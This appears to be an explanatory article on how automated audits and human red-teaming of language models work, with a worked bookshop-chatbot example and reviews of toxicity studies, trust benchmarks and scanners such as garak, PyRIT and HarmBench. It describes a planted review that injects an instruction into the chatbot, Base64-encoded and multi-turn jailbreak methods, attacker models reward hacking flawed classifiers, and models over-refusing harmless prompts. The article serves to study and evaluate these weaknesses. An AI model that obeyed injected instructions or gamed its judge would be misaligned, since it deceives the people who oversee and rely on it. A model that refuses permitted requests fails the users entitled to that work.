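# Automated auditing of language models compared with human red-teaming

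## What automated audits and human red-teaming are

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to write, translate, summarise and answer questions. It may also insult its reader, invent a court case or give instructions for something dangerous. Engineers cannot rule out such faults by reading the program, because the model's behaviour comes from numerical settings adjusted during training rather than from rules that someone wrote. So developers, public institutes and outside researchers test models by sending them inputs and studying the outputs. The computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, quoted in *Opening AI's black box* (Scheffler, 2026), describes an AI audit as a systematic way of probing a system and measuring its outputs, without direct access to its internals, to infer how it works and how it affects society.

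In human red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its faults. In an automated audit, software or another model supplies the inputs, scores the outputs, or both. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations that build generative AI, describes the boundaries between red-teaming, algorithm auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred.

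### The four parts of an audit

An audit needs a target model, a source of probes, a judge, and a method for turning many judgements into a score, whether people or software run it. Suppose a bookshop that sells detective novels puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The owner gives the chatbot one rule: never reveal who committed the murder. Before the site opens, she wants to know how reliably the chatbot follows this rule.

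The target model is the language model under test, here the chatbot. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat its settings as part of the target. These include the owner's standing instructions and the "temperature", a number that controls how random the choice of words is. Changing either may change the replies, so a result for one configuration of the chatbot may not hold for another.

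A probe is one test input or a family of related inputs. The owner asks a shop assistant to write some probes. The assistant picks forty novels and writes up to five messages for each. In some, he asks outright for the murderer's name. In others, he claims to have lost the last chapter or asks the chatbot to rule out the suspects one at a time.

He also acts as the judge, which is whoever or whatever decides that an output counts as a failure. A judge can be a person, a fixed rule, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Most of the two hundred replies are easy to mark, but in one the chatbot clears all but one suspect without naming the murderer. The assistant counts this as a failure, although the owner never mentioned such a case.

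He marks twelve of the 200 replies as failures, and they involve six of the 40 novels. If a novel counts as a failure when any of its five replies reveals the ending, the score is 6 out of 40, or 15%. Testers call this the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge considers met within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the name is misleading because it suggests the share of *attacks* that worked, which here would be 12 out of 200, or 6%. Both percentages are correct. Allowing fifty messages per novel would probably raise the 15%, even if the chatbot stayed the same.

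Software can also do this work. One program inserts each of the forty titles into five prewritten requests and sends the resulting two hundred messages. Another searches every reply for the murderer's name. The run takes minutes, and the owner can repeat it whenever she changes the chatbot. But the name search flags a reply that only lists the murderer among seven suspects, and it misses a reply that identifies the murderer as "the victim's sister". The owner could replace the name search with a language model that receives the reply, the novel's solution and a written definition of what counts as revealing it. That model would probably catch the reply about the sister, but it would make mistakes of its own.

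A judge's true positive rate is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. To measure either rate, someone must first decide what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore distinguish the criterion, which is the ruling an expert would make after carefully applying the policy, from the judge, which stands in for that expert, often poorly. The shop assistant had no written criterion either, so he made one up when he met the case of the last remaining suspect, and another assistant might have made up a different one.

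### Three degrees of automation

The bookshop's program sends the same fixed list of two hundred messages to every chatbot the owner considers buying, so she can compare their scores. But it cannot follow up if a chatbot wavers, because it always sends the next message on the list. More generally, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can behave correctly on a fixed benchmark and still fail when the framing shifts slightly, the conversation runs over several turns, or the model has tools to use. Manual red-teaming has the depth that such lists lack, but it is expensive and hard to reproduce.

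A program that searches for failures uses each reply to choose its next probe. In the bookshop, an attacking model would write a request, a judge would score how close the reply came to a reveal, and the attacking model would use the score to rewrite the request, repeating the process many times. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) lists several designs of this sort. Some repeatedly refine a prompt against the target, some divide the attacking and optimising between several models, and some train the attacking model itself. The judge's mistakes do more damage in such a search than they would if it only scored replies to a fixed list of prompts. A search guided by the name-matching judge would soon settle on asking for lists of suspects. Every reply would be scored as a "success", and the owner would learn nothing about her rule.

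In the most automated audits, an AI agent holds a whole conversation with the target. Feffer, Qian and colleagues use "agent" for an autonomous or semi-autonomous system that can evaluate a generative AI system. A person gives the auditor a seed instruction, which is a short plain-language description of a situation, such as a customer who chats at length about the craft of crime writing and then wants help with an essay on the ending. The auditor plays the customer, reads each answer and decides what to write next. A judge then reads the full transcript, which can expose failures that no single reply contains. For example, if the chatbot clears one suspect in each of six messages, the customer can identify the murderer only by putting all six together. However, two runs from the same seed instruction may go quite differently, which makes it harder to compare chatbots.

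People stay involved at every degree of automation. They picked the forty novels, decided what the search program would look for, and wrote the seed instruction.

### Where the term comes from, and why developers use both

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for assigning some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces formal use of the term to the 1960s at the latest, with a "blue team" standing for the United States. The idea is much older, and Gillespie and colleagues relay a comparison with the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic church appointed in the thirteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

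Cybersecurity adopted the term "red team" for teams that break into an organisation's computer systems at its request. The meaning broadened again with generative AI. A red team may still look for security holes, but it increasingly tries to provoke a model into hateful, biased or false responses before users do. Users can trigger such responses by accident as well as on purpose, so the team may imitate an ordinary customer asking an innocent question.

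Official definitions are broad. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, described AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, keeps nearly the same wording. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues object that such a definition doesn't specify which faults the exercise should catch, who should take part or what should be done with the findings. They also cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who think of it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, likewise leaves red-team testing out of its guidance on evaluation, but notes that software can do some of this testing, such as checking whether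 a model refuses requests it should refuse.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three methods. In manual red-teaming, people write the prompts, talk to the model and assess its outputs. In automated red-teaming, AI models or templates generate the prompts, and classifiers sometimes grade the outputs. Mixed methods combine the two, for instance when people write an initial set of prompts and a model generates more from them. OpenAI uses all three.

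The work is divided according to the weaknesses of each method. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated methods easily produce many attacks, but they have tended to either repeat well-known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. People supply more varied ideas, and Ahmad and colleagues value them most when a system is so new that nobody yet knows what a good benchmark for it would measure. But human testing takes time and money, and it can harm testers, who have to think like attackers and read vile material. As models improve, testers also need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. In the bookshop, combining the two methods would mean that the shop assistant discovers the trick of clearing suspects one at a time, and a program then tries it on every novel in stock each Monday.

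### Threat models, coverage and validity

Before testing, the tester has to settle a threat model, the stated list of harms, attackers and conditions that a test covers. Ahmad and colleagues reduce this to the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" When the test is meant to produce a number, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a more exact threat model that specifies what counts as success, the range of goals from which the test draws its sample, and the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. The shop assistant's unwritten threat model was roughly a customer who types in English, has five tries, cannot see the chatbot's settings and wants the ending of a novel the shop stocks.

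The right test depends on who the attacker is. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines jailbreaking by its aim of bypassing a system's safeguards. The customer who talks the chatbot into naming the murderer has jailbroken it. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page, which diverts the model from its user's task. For example, a prankster could post a review on the shop's website that contains an order to name the murderer. When an innocent customer asks whether the book is any good, the chatbot consults the reviews and reveals the ending, so the user is the victim. The assistant's two hundred messages would not have caught this attack. Vassilev and colleagues call it *indirect* prompt injection,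 because they also use "prompt injection" for instructions that the user types.

That gap is a matter of coverage, the share of possible failures that a test could have detected. A larger test doesn't necessarily have more coverage. Sending another hundred thousand messages from the same five templates would teach testers more about those templates but nothing about reviews, customers who write in French, or a chatbot that keeps the secret by inventing a false ending. Feffer, Qian and colleagues write, "Risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery." The instructions given to testers, human or artificial, limit in advance which harms they can find, and the researchers want testers to publish those instructions along with the results.

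Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a lack of validity with a deliberately silly rule that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise and any two judges would agree on every case, but the score has nothing to do with safety. The flaws in real tests are harder to see. The probes may request things that are acceptable, as when a list of "forbidden" questions includes the author's date of birth, or the judge may react to something other than the failure, as the name search did. Repeating the test does not help, since a flawed judge can return the same wrong percentage every week. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in 2026, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning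 to emerge".

### Finding a failure and measuring how often failures occur

One transcript in which the chatbot names the murderer, checked by someone who has read the book, proves that it can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their requirements for measurement, because its purpose is to find examples, including kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. The assistant may follow hunches, drop a dull line of questioning and press harder where the chatbot wavers. This helps him find failures but makes his count of them a worse guide to how the chatbot behaves in general.

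Estimating how often a model fails requires careful sampling, which isn't necessary when only looking for failures. If the assistant drew his forty novels at random from the two thousand in stock, then 6 out of 40 is a rough estimate for the whole stock, given five attempts per novel and his own judgement of what counts as a spoiler. If he chose forty famous titles because he expected the model to know how they end, the owner can learn little from the result about the other 1,960. The share of customers who will have a novel spoiled is a separate quantity, which depends on how many of them ask and how hard they push.

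A test that finds no failures needs to be interpreted with the same care. Suppose the assistant had tested forty random novels and found no failure. A chatbot that fails on 7% of the stock would still pass such a test about one time in twenty, and the test would give no information about the kinds of attack he did not try. If a human team finds eleven jailbreaks and a program measures a success rate of 3%, the results do not necessarily conflict. To relate them, a reader would need to know how the team chose what to attempt, how many attempts were unsuccessful, and whether both judges would have marked the same replies as failures.

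## Toxicity: model-written prompts scored by a classifier

Before 2022, researchers who wanted to provoke a chatbot into offensive language mostly had people write the prompts, either one at a time or as templates for a program to fill in. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the prompts instead.

### One model questions another

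The attacker, the target and the judge were all versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher. The attacker wrote questions for the target, a chatbot that ran on the full model, which has 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An opening text described the chatbot as a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant. The judge was a much smaller version that the researchers had trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations in which people were paid to try to make chatbots say offensive things. It calculated the probability that each reply was offensive and flagged those at 0.5 or above.

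For the first round, the researchers gave the attacking model the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list. They collected half a million different questions, many of them small talk about work, school, family and hobbies. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

The researchers then tried three ways to make the questions more effective. The first put five earlier questions into the list as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The second trained the attacker on the successful questions. The third and most powerful was reinforcement learning, in which the attacker wrote a question, received a reward based on the judge's score for the reply, and shifted towards questions that earned higher rewards. To keep the attacker from settling on a single question, the researchers penalised it for straying from its starting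 point. For comparison, they also sent the target 2,598 opening questions that people had written for the dialogue dataset.

| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Questions themselves offensive | Similarity between questions (higher means more repetitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| List heading only | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| List with successful examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
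| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the weak penalty, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had converged on questions about what Gopher would do if nobody could see it, which tend to draw replies about spying on people and getting away with things.

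People did about as well as the strongly penalised attacker, but by cruder means, since more than a third of their questions were offensive themselves. Of the 100 phrases in the program's questions most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human dataset. Perez and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other, which seems right, but the 11.7% is weak evidence of how well a human team could have done against Gopher. The people had written their questions for other chatbots and never saw Gopher's replies, whereas the reinforcement learner was trained on them. The comparison also used only the opening lines of their conversations. When the attacking model held whole conversations with the target, offensive replies tended to become more common as the conversation went on.

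All these percentages depend on the classifier, which matched the human labels in the dialogue dataset 84.5% of the time. The researchers found that it labeled the attacker's questions offensive 3.5 times too often. In its training data the human provocateur always spoke first, so it had learned to associate speaking first with being offensive. Putting "Hello" before each question fixed this, but other errors probably remained. One of the replies it scored as most likely to be offensive said the world would be better off if the chatbot had gone back in time and killed baby Hitler. Perez and colleagues advise using a flawed classifier only to find candidates for further checking, but they don't report how many of the 18,444 flagged replies a person would have called offensive. Because only 3.7% of replies were flagged, even a modest false positive rate could account for many of them.

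### Rewarding the attacker for novelty

The attacker keeps generating questions about invisibility because of how it is rewarded. Suppose it has found one question that works nine times out of ten and has never tried a thousand others. Repeating that question gives an average reward of 0.9, while a new one will probably give less. Each repetition also makes the question more likely to come up again, and the reward for a success doesn't fall with repetition. A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model keeps the questions varied, but it also keeps the attacker close to a model that wasn't good at eliciting toxic replies.

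Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, changed what the attacker earns. In words, their reward is:

toxicity of the reply − penalty for straying from ordinary language + bonus for randomness + bonus for novelty

The novelty bonus compares each new prompt with all the prompts the attacker has already written, both by counting shared sequences of words and by comparing meanings. To compare meanings, a program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A prompt therefore loses value each time the attacker repeats it. The bonus for randomness helped only slightly on its own, because an attacker can keep choosing at random among the same few prompts.

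The curiosity-driven attacker, a GPT-2 model with only 137 million parameters, found about 50,000 distinct prompts that drew replies scoring above 0.9 for toxicity from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Four runs of ordinary reinforcement learning found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts.

Hong and colleagues then chose a harder target, a chat version of Meta's LLaMA2 that had been extensively trained to avoid toxic replies. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) had found that larger models with this kind of training were harder for human attackers to provoke. LLaMA2's developers had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. The curious attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies rated toxic by the same type of classifier.

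For a human comparison, Hong and colleagues gave 16 participants, drawn from among themselves and their co-workers, five minutes each with LLaMA2 to write prompts that would elicit toxic replies. The participants produced 100 test cases, and none drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign of the strength of automatic red-teaming, which can find effective test cases "that humans might overlook".

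### What the attacker had found

The paper includes 14 of the 196 replies. Many are false and most are silly, but few people would call them toxic. None contains a slur, a threat or an obscenity, and the closest to an insult is a statement that a Chinese cook has no personal life. One prompt was about how to find out whether a cat is a good friend. LLaMA2's reply contained thanks for the question and the claim that cats cannot be friends with humans because they are not sentient. The classifier gave this reply a toxicity probability of 0.987. A reply explaining that a language model cannot realistically become a doctor scored 0.94, and one claiming that dogs and cats cannot live in the same house scored 0.91.

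The examples suggest how this happened. The classifier was trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech, which can consist of calm statements that some group lacks intelligence or feeling. "They do not have the cognitive abilities" would be hateful about an ethnic group but not about cats. LLaMA2's system prompt instructed it to explain why whenever a question made no sense, so it answered muddled questions about pets or children by politely explaining what pets or children cannot do, and the classifier scored these explanations as hate speech.

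The attacker's reward was the classifier's score, which could be high either because a reply was toxic or because the classifier mislabeled a harmless one. Training had made toxic replies from LLaMA2 rare but had not removed the classifier's mistakes, so those mistakes became the easier source of reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. The bookshop program that converged on asking for lists of suspects had the same problem. A novelty bonus doesn't help here, because it rewards the attacker for finding many different ways to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

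Human participants told to make a chatbot say toxic things would try to get abuse out of it and have no reason to ask about friendship with cats. If LLaMA2 refused all their requests, they failed at a harder task than the one the program solved. But they may not have failed, because the study reports only how the classifier rated the replies, and a nasty reply that it rated too low would have counted as a miss.

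They also had very few tries. For LLaMA2, Hong and colleagues kept the set-up they had used against two easier targets, where the program generated 40,000 prompts per run. If it generated as many against LLaMA2, its 196 successes amount to about one prompt in 200. Someone with that success rate who wrote 100 prompts would have no successes about 60% of the time. The pilot study therefore can't show that people are worse at this than the program, even if we accept the classifier's scores.

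Hong and colleagues worried that their attacker might overfit to its judge, so they had other classifiers and GPT-4 assess replies from a different target, Dolly. The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of two other classifiers (0.92 and 0.95), although classifiers can share mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the judge on about 75% of the replies. It is unclear how many of the judge's "toxic" verdicts GPT-4 rejected, because the published summary figures don't match the table. The share is nearly half if the table is labelled correctly, and about one in eight if its axes are swapped. The check did not cover the 196 replies from LLaMA2, which a different classifier had judged.

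### How well classifiers match human raters

People disagree about toxicity too, which limits how well any classifier can match them. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), agreement between student raters was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Earlier datasets ranged from 0.46 to 0.64. A language model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) compared a model with three game researchers on 100 chat messages. Agreement averaged 0.53 between the model and the researchers, and 0.55 among the researchers. Figures are higher when the material is clearer. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini matched human judgements on 93% of 400 items, a raw percentage that includes agreement by chance. On ready-made test sentences, its accuracy was 99% in English and 96% in Singlish, the English-based vernacular of Singapore.

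Averages like these can hide a systematic error. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had language models judge the toxicity of news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Among the comments that the crowd considered harmless, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku called a friendly recommendation to read an "awesome article" toxic when it was addressed to "you", but not when "they" replaced "you". All seven language models in the study had this bias to some extent. Such an error is more dangerous in a search than random noise of the same size, because an attacker can learn and exploit it. However, Haiku did not show the bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so auditors should check what errors their judge makes on the kind of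 text they audit.

Dialect is another source of systematic error. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran toxic-bert, a widely available classifier, on collections of African American English and standard American English. The African American English texts had an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the standard American English texts, and their average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high. Two collections can differ in content as well as dialect, but *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies that found the same tendency in other classifiers. An audit that used such a classifier would penalise a chatbot for answering some users in their own dialect.

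Changing the classifier can also change the result. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) gave the same model replies to the judges from four safety benchmarks. Most pairs of judges agreed only slightly more than chance, partly because they look for different things, such as refusals or hate speech. But even the two judges that both measure toxicity had an agreement of only 0.08 to 0.33. These were Perspective, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and a ToxiGen classifier of the type that scored LLaMA2's remark about cats.

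Even a single classifier may score the same text differently over time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, it labelled 49% fewer prompts toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark, although the models had not changed.

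### What replaces Perspective

Perspective had been the usual tool for measuring toxicity since its launch in 2017, but Perez and colleagues rejected it as inaccurate for dialogue because it ignored earlier turns. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, citing "less demand for a standalone tool" in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, results that depend on Perspective can be reproduced only where someone has saved the scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million texts for this purpose.

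Many researchers had already switched to general-purpose language models for scoring toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used them because Perspective estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The 0.987 for the reply about cats likewise measured confidence. In that paper, ratings from an OpenAI model correlated with human ratings at 0.77, and those from a small open Google model, which cost about $20 to run, at 0.72. In *Optimus* (2025), classifiers built on LLaMA2 outperformed both Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service.

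Hartmann and colleagues find faults in all the obvious successors. Detoxify, the most popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data and shares its idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model name that users put in their requests. Users can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep a fixed copy, but both take a written policy as part of their input, so the definition of toxicity depends on who writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with recorded versions, published judging instructions, and human labels wherever possible.

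Yue and Vance propose having a model score every text while people label only a random sample, weighted towards the texts that matter most to the result. The human labels then correct the model's estimate. Haiku's scores had shown comments growing more toxic deeper into a thread, but the crowd's ratings had not. In simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to expose this error in a collection of 1.25 million comments.

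## Trustworthiness: test suites and vulnerability scanners

A toxicity score measures only one kind of fault. A hospital or bank choosing a language model wants to know whether it is trustworthy, which depends on several properties. A model that never insults anyone may still give out a stranger's email address, and one that refuses every dangerous request may also refuse a harmless question about killing weeds. Researchers have therefore divided trustworthiness into dimensions and tested each separately. Many then combine the results into one number, which again hides the differences between dimensions.

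### Dividing trustworthiness into dimensions

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Five were toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and machine ethics (recognising whether an act is wrong). The other three were robustness to text altered to mislead the model, to unfamiliar styles and topics, and to misleading worked examples in the prompt.

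Each dimension has its own tests and a formula that turns the results into a score out of 100. For stereotypes, a program presents statements about demographic groups on 16 topics, such as drug addiction and leadership, and the score falls as the model agrees with more of them. For toxicity, Perspective rates the replies, and only the worst reply to each prompt counts. For fairness, the model makes predictions about people, and the score falls if one group gets favourable predictions more often than another. The toxicity and stereotype tests are run with both an ordinary system prompt and one written to make the model misbehave.

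In *TrustLLM*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 500 papers and chose a different set of eight dimensions of trustworthiness: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They tested 16 models on the first six, using more than 30 datasets, and ranked the models on each task. They did not test the last two because they found them too difficult to benchmark.

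Much of the scoring in trustworthiness test suites depends on whether a model refuses. In TrustLLM, refusing counts in a model's favour on 1,300 jailbreak prompts and against it on 200 harmless prompts that test for excessive caution. Llama2-7b refused 57% of the harmless prompts, and without that test its caution would have looked entirely like a strength. The project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, lists 27 tasks. Eight reward refusals and only one explicitly penalises them, although a model that refused everything would also do badly on tasks that require a correct answer.

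Sun and colleagues noticed that their trustworthiness rankings often resembled leaderboards for general ability. They took this as evidence that trustworthiness and usefulness go together. Some of the resemblance comes from the tests themselves, since a model can't check a fact or recognise a stereotype unless it understands the text.

### What an average hides

Wang and colleagues also tested several small open models. The table shows their scores for one of these and for the two OpenAI models, with a plain mean added in the last row. Higher scores are better in every row.

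| Dimension | Llama 2 (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 80.0 | 47.0 | 41.0 |
| Stereotypes | 97.6 | 87.0 | 77.0 |
| Robustness to altered text | 51.0 | 56.7 | 64.0 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar styles and topics | 75.7 | 73.6 | 87.6 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | 55.5 | 81.3 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 97.4 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| Machine ethics | 40.6 | 86.4 | 76.6 |
| Fairness | 100.0 | 77.6 | 63.7 |
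| Plain mean | 74.7 | 72.5 | 69.2 |

GPT-4 is the least trustworthy of the three models by mean score, but each row's score is also an average. GPT-4's 41 for toxicity combines about 76 under the ordinary system prompt with less than 10 under the hostile one. Llama 2 scores about 80 under both, so the large gap between the two models appears only under the hostile prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 does worse under attack because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. The 41 doesn't describe GPT-4's behavior under either prompt, and a company that writes its own system prompt would learn more from the 76.

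Llama 2 may have scored 100 for fairness because it made the same prediction about everyone. A model that does this treats all groups alike, so it gets a perfect score even if its predictions are useless. Three other small models also scored 100. One of them, MPT-7B, got 51% on a moral test with two possible answers, and under jailbreaking prompts it misjudged every immoral act. A model that gave the same answer to every question would get much the same results. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher fairness score also indicates weaker prediction.

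Readers also can't tell from a score how its component tests were weighted. In the formula for privacy, leaks of email addresses from the training data count for 40% and two other tests count for 30% each, but the published scores match equal weights. GPT-4 has 66.1 in the table and would have 67.2 by the formula. The difference is small, but even smaller differences can change rankings.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), by Huang, Gao and colleagues, several of whom had worked on TrustLLM, introduces TrustGen, a test suite that generates new tests instead of reusing a fixed list. TrustGen still averages each model's results into a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model Yi-Lightning have almost the same average, at 78.6 and 78.7, although Claude scores 8 points higher for safety and 23 points lower for "advanced AI risk".

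The top four models in that ranking are within 0.34 points of one another. But 16 of the 19 models have fairness and privacy scores that are identical to two decimal places. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the averages include these scores. Correcting one model's privacy score by three points would change its average by 0.43, which could move it from fourth place to first.

### One run of a scanner

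A vulnerability scanner has a narrower purpose than a test suite. It looks for weaknesses in one system, usually so that its user can fix them. The best known for language models is garak, a free program from the chip company NVIDIA. *garak* (2024) compares the program to Nmap, which finds the machines and services on a network by sending it packets of data and analysing the responses. garak is still in use. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) recommends it to a team that has just built an internal chatbot and wants to test it immediately on its own hardware.

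Suppose the owner of the bookshop wants to scan her chatbot with garak. She first sets up a generator, the component that connects garak to the chatbot. She then picks a probe that tests whether the chatbot obeys an instruction to print a forbidden phrase when the instruction is encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. She could also add a "buff", which alters the prompts before they reach the chatbot, for instance by rewording them. A harness then runs the probe and passes every output to a detector, garak's name for a judge, which here searches for the forbidden phrase.

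Suppose the probe has 40 prompts and the owner asks for five replies to each. The report might show that 186 of the 200 replies passed, a failure rate of 7%, and she can read the 14 failures in the log. The detector can make the same two kinds of error as the shop's earlier name search. Two of the 14 replies might quote the phrase while refusing to follow the instruction, and three of the 186 might follow it in slightly different words. She would have to read all 200 replies to find every such error.

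garak also has no probe for spoilers, such as a murderer's identity, though its probes cover many common weaknesses, including prompt injection, bias and invented facts. The owner, or someone who can program, would have to write a probe and a detector for her rule. garak's developers designed it to be extended in this way because they regard securing language models as "an under-defined process".

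### Scripts and standard lists

Microsoft's PyRIT gives testers parts for scripting their own scans instead of a ready-made scan. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes these parts: attack strategies that run over several turns, converters that put a request into another form or medium, and scorers that may be a language model, a commercial filter or the tester's own rule. With PyRIT, the owner could have an attacking model pose as a chatty customer for ten turns and have a scorer check the whole conversation for the murderer's identity. But she would need to know which attacks suit a chatbot like hers and how to configure them. Dheekonda helped create PyRIT and now works for a company with a competing product, so he knows PyRIT's difficulties well but also has a reason to stress them.

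Two testers who each script their own attacks will probably get results that can't be compared. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier research on automated attacks. They therefore set a common list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

Many requests on earlier lists were for things that anyone could look up. One of the new list's researchers spent ten minutes with Google on requests sampled from two older lists and found answers to half or slightly more, but found none for HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background material. The researchers also removed requests that many people would make for good reasons. The list sets a common task, but it doesn't cover every owner's needs, and translating it into other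 languages raises its own difficulties.

For each behaviour, an attack method writes a number of test cases. The attack success rate is

successful test cases ÷ all test cases

so it counts attempts rather than goals. A case succeeds if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it does it badly. A keylogger that doesn't work still counts. This separates a model's willingness from its skill, which is useful for testing safety training but means that the score is not a measure of danger.

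These cases are hard to judge. Many earlier studies searched replies for particular phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that, with such a judge, changing only the permitted length of the reply could shift the success rate by up to 30%. A short limit can cut a reply off before the phrase appears. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments) and trained their own classifier. They also gave classifiers a preliminary test on three kinds of difficult text: replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful replies to a different request. Many classifiers that researchers already used did poorly.

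In HarmBench, no attack worked well on every model, and every model was weak against at least one attack. Within a family of models, size made no difference to robustness, except on requests for copyrighted text. This contradicts the earlier finding that larger models were harder for people to provoke, although the two studies used different attackers and models. One of HarmBench's 18 methods was a human baseline, made up of jailbreaks that people had already written. It measures how well those prompts worked, but not what the people who wrote them could have done if they had seen a refusal and tried again.

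### An agent that assembles the tests

By 2026 there were so many attack methods that choosing among them took a lot of work. Dheekonda and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode built a system that gives this work to an AI agent. An operator describes a goal in ordinary language. The agent then selects from more than 45 attack strategies, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scorers, writes a script, runs it and sorts the results by severity. Dreadnode's agent mainly combines known techniques, whereas Petri, an AI auditor described in a later section, makes up its own scenarios as it goes.

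The company tried it on Meta's Llama Scout, a model from April 2025. The agent ran 674 attacks based on 68 harmful goals in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code. Some attacks built up to the harmful request over a conversation, and others had an attacking model rewrite the request many times and discard the weaker versions. The system reported an attack success rate of 85%.

That figure is 573 "findings" divided by 674 attacks, but the system classed only 401 of the attacks as full jailbreaks. It classed another 20 as partial jailbreaks and the remaining 253 as refusals. If each attack produced at most one finding, 152 of the findings came from refusals. These are probably the findings that the system rated low in severity, since there were also exactly 152 of those. Full jailbreaks made up 59.5% of the attacks, which is the better number to quote and is still bad for Llama Scout.

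The rates for the three types of attack are 96%, 100% and 100%. No average of these can be 85%, so they must count something else, perhaps goals for which at least one attempt succeeded. The severity labels also cover very different things. The system rated a working plan for ransomware critical and a job advertisement in gendered language high. Both received the maximum score of 1.0 because the score measures how fully the model complied.

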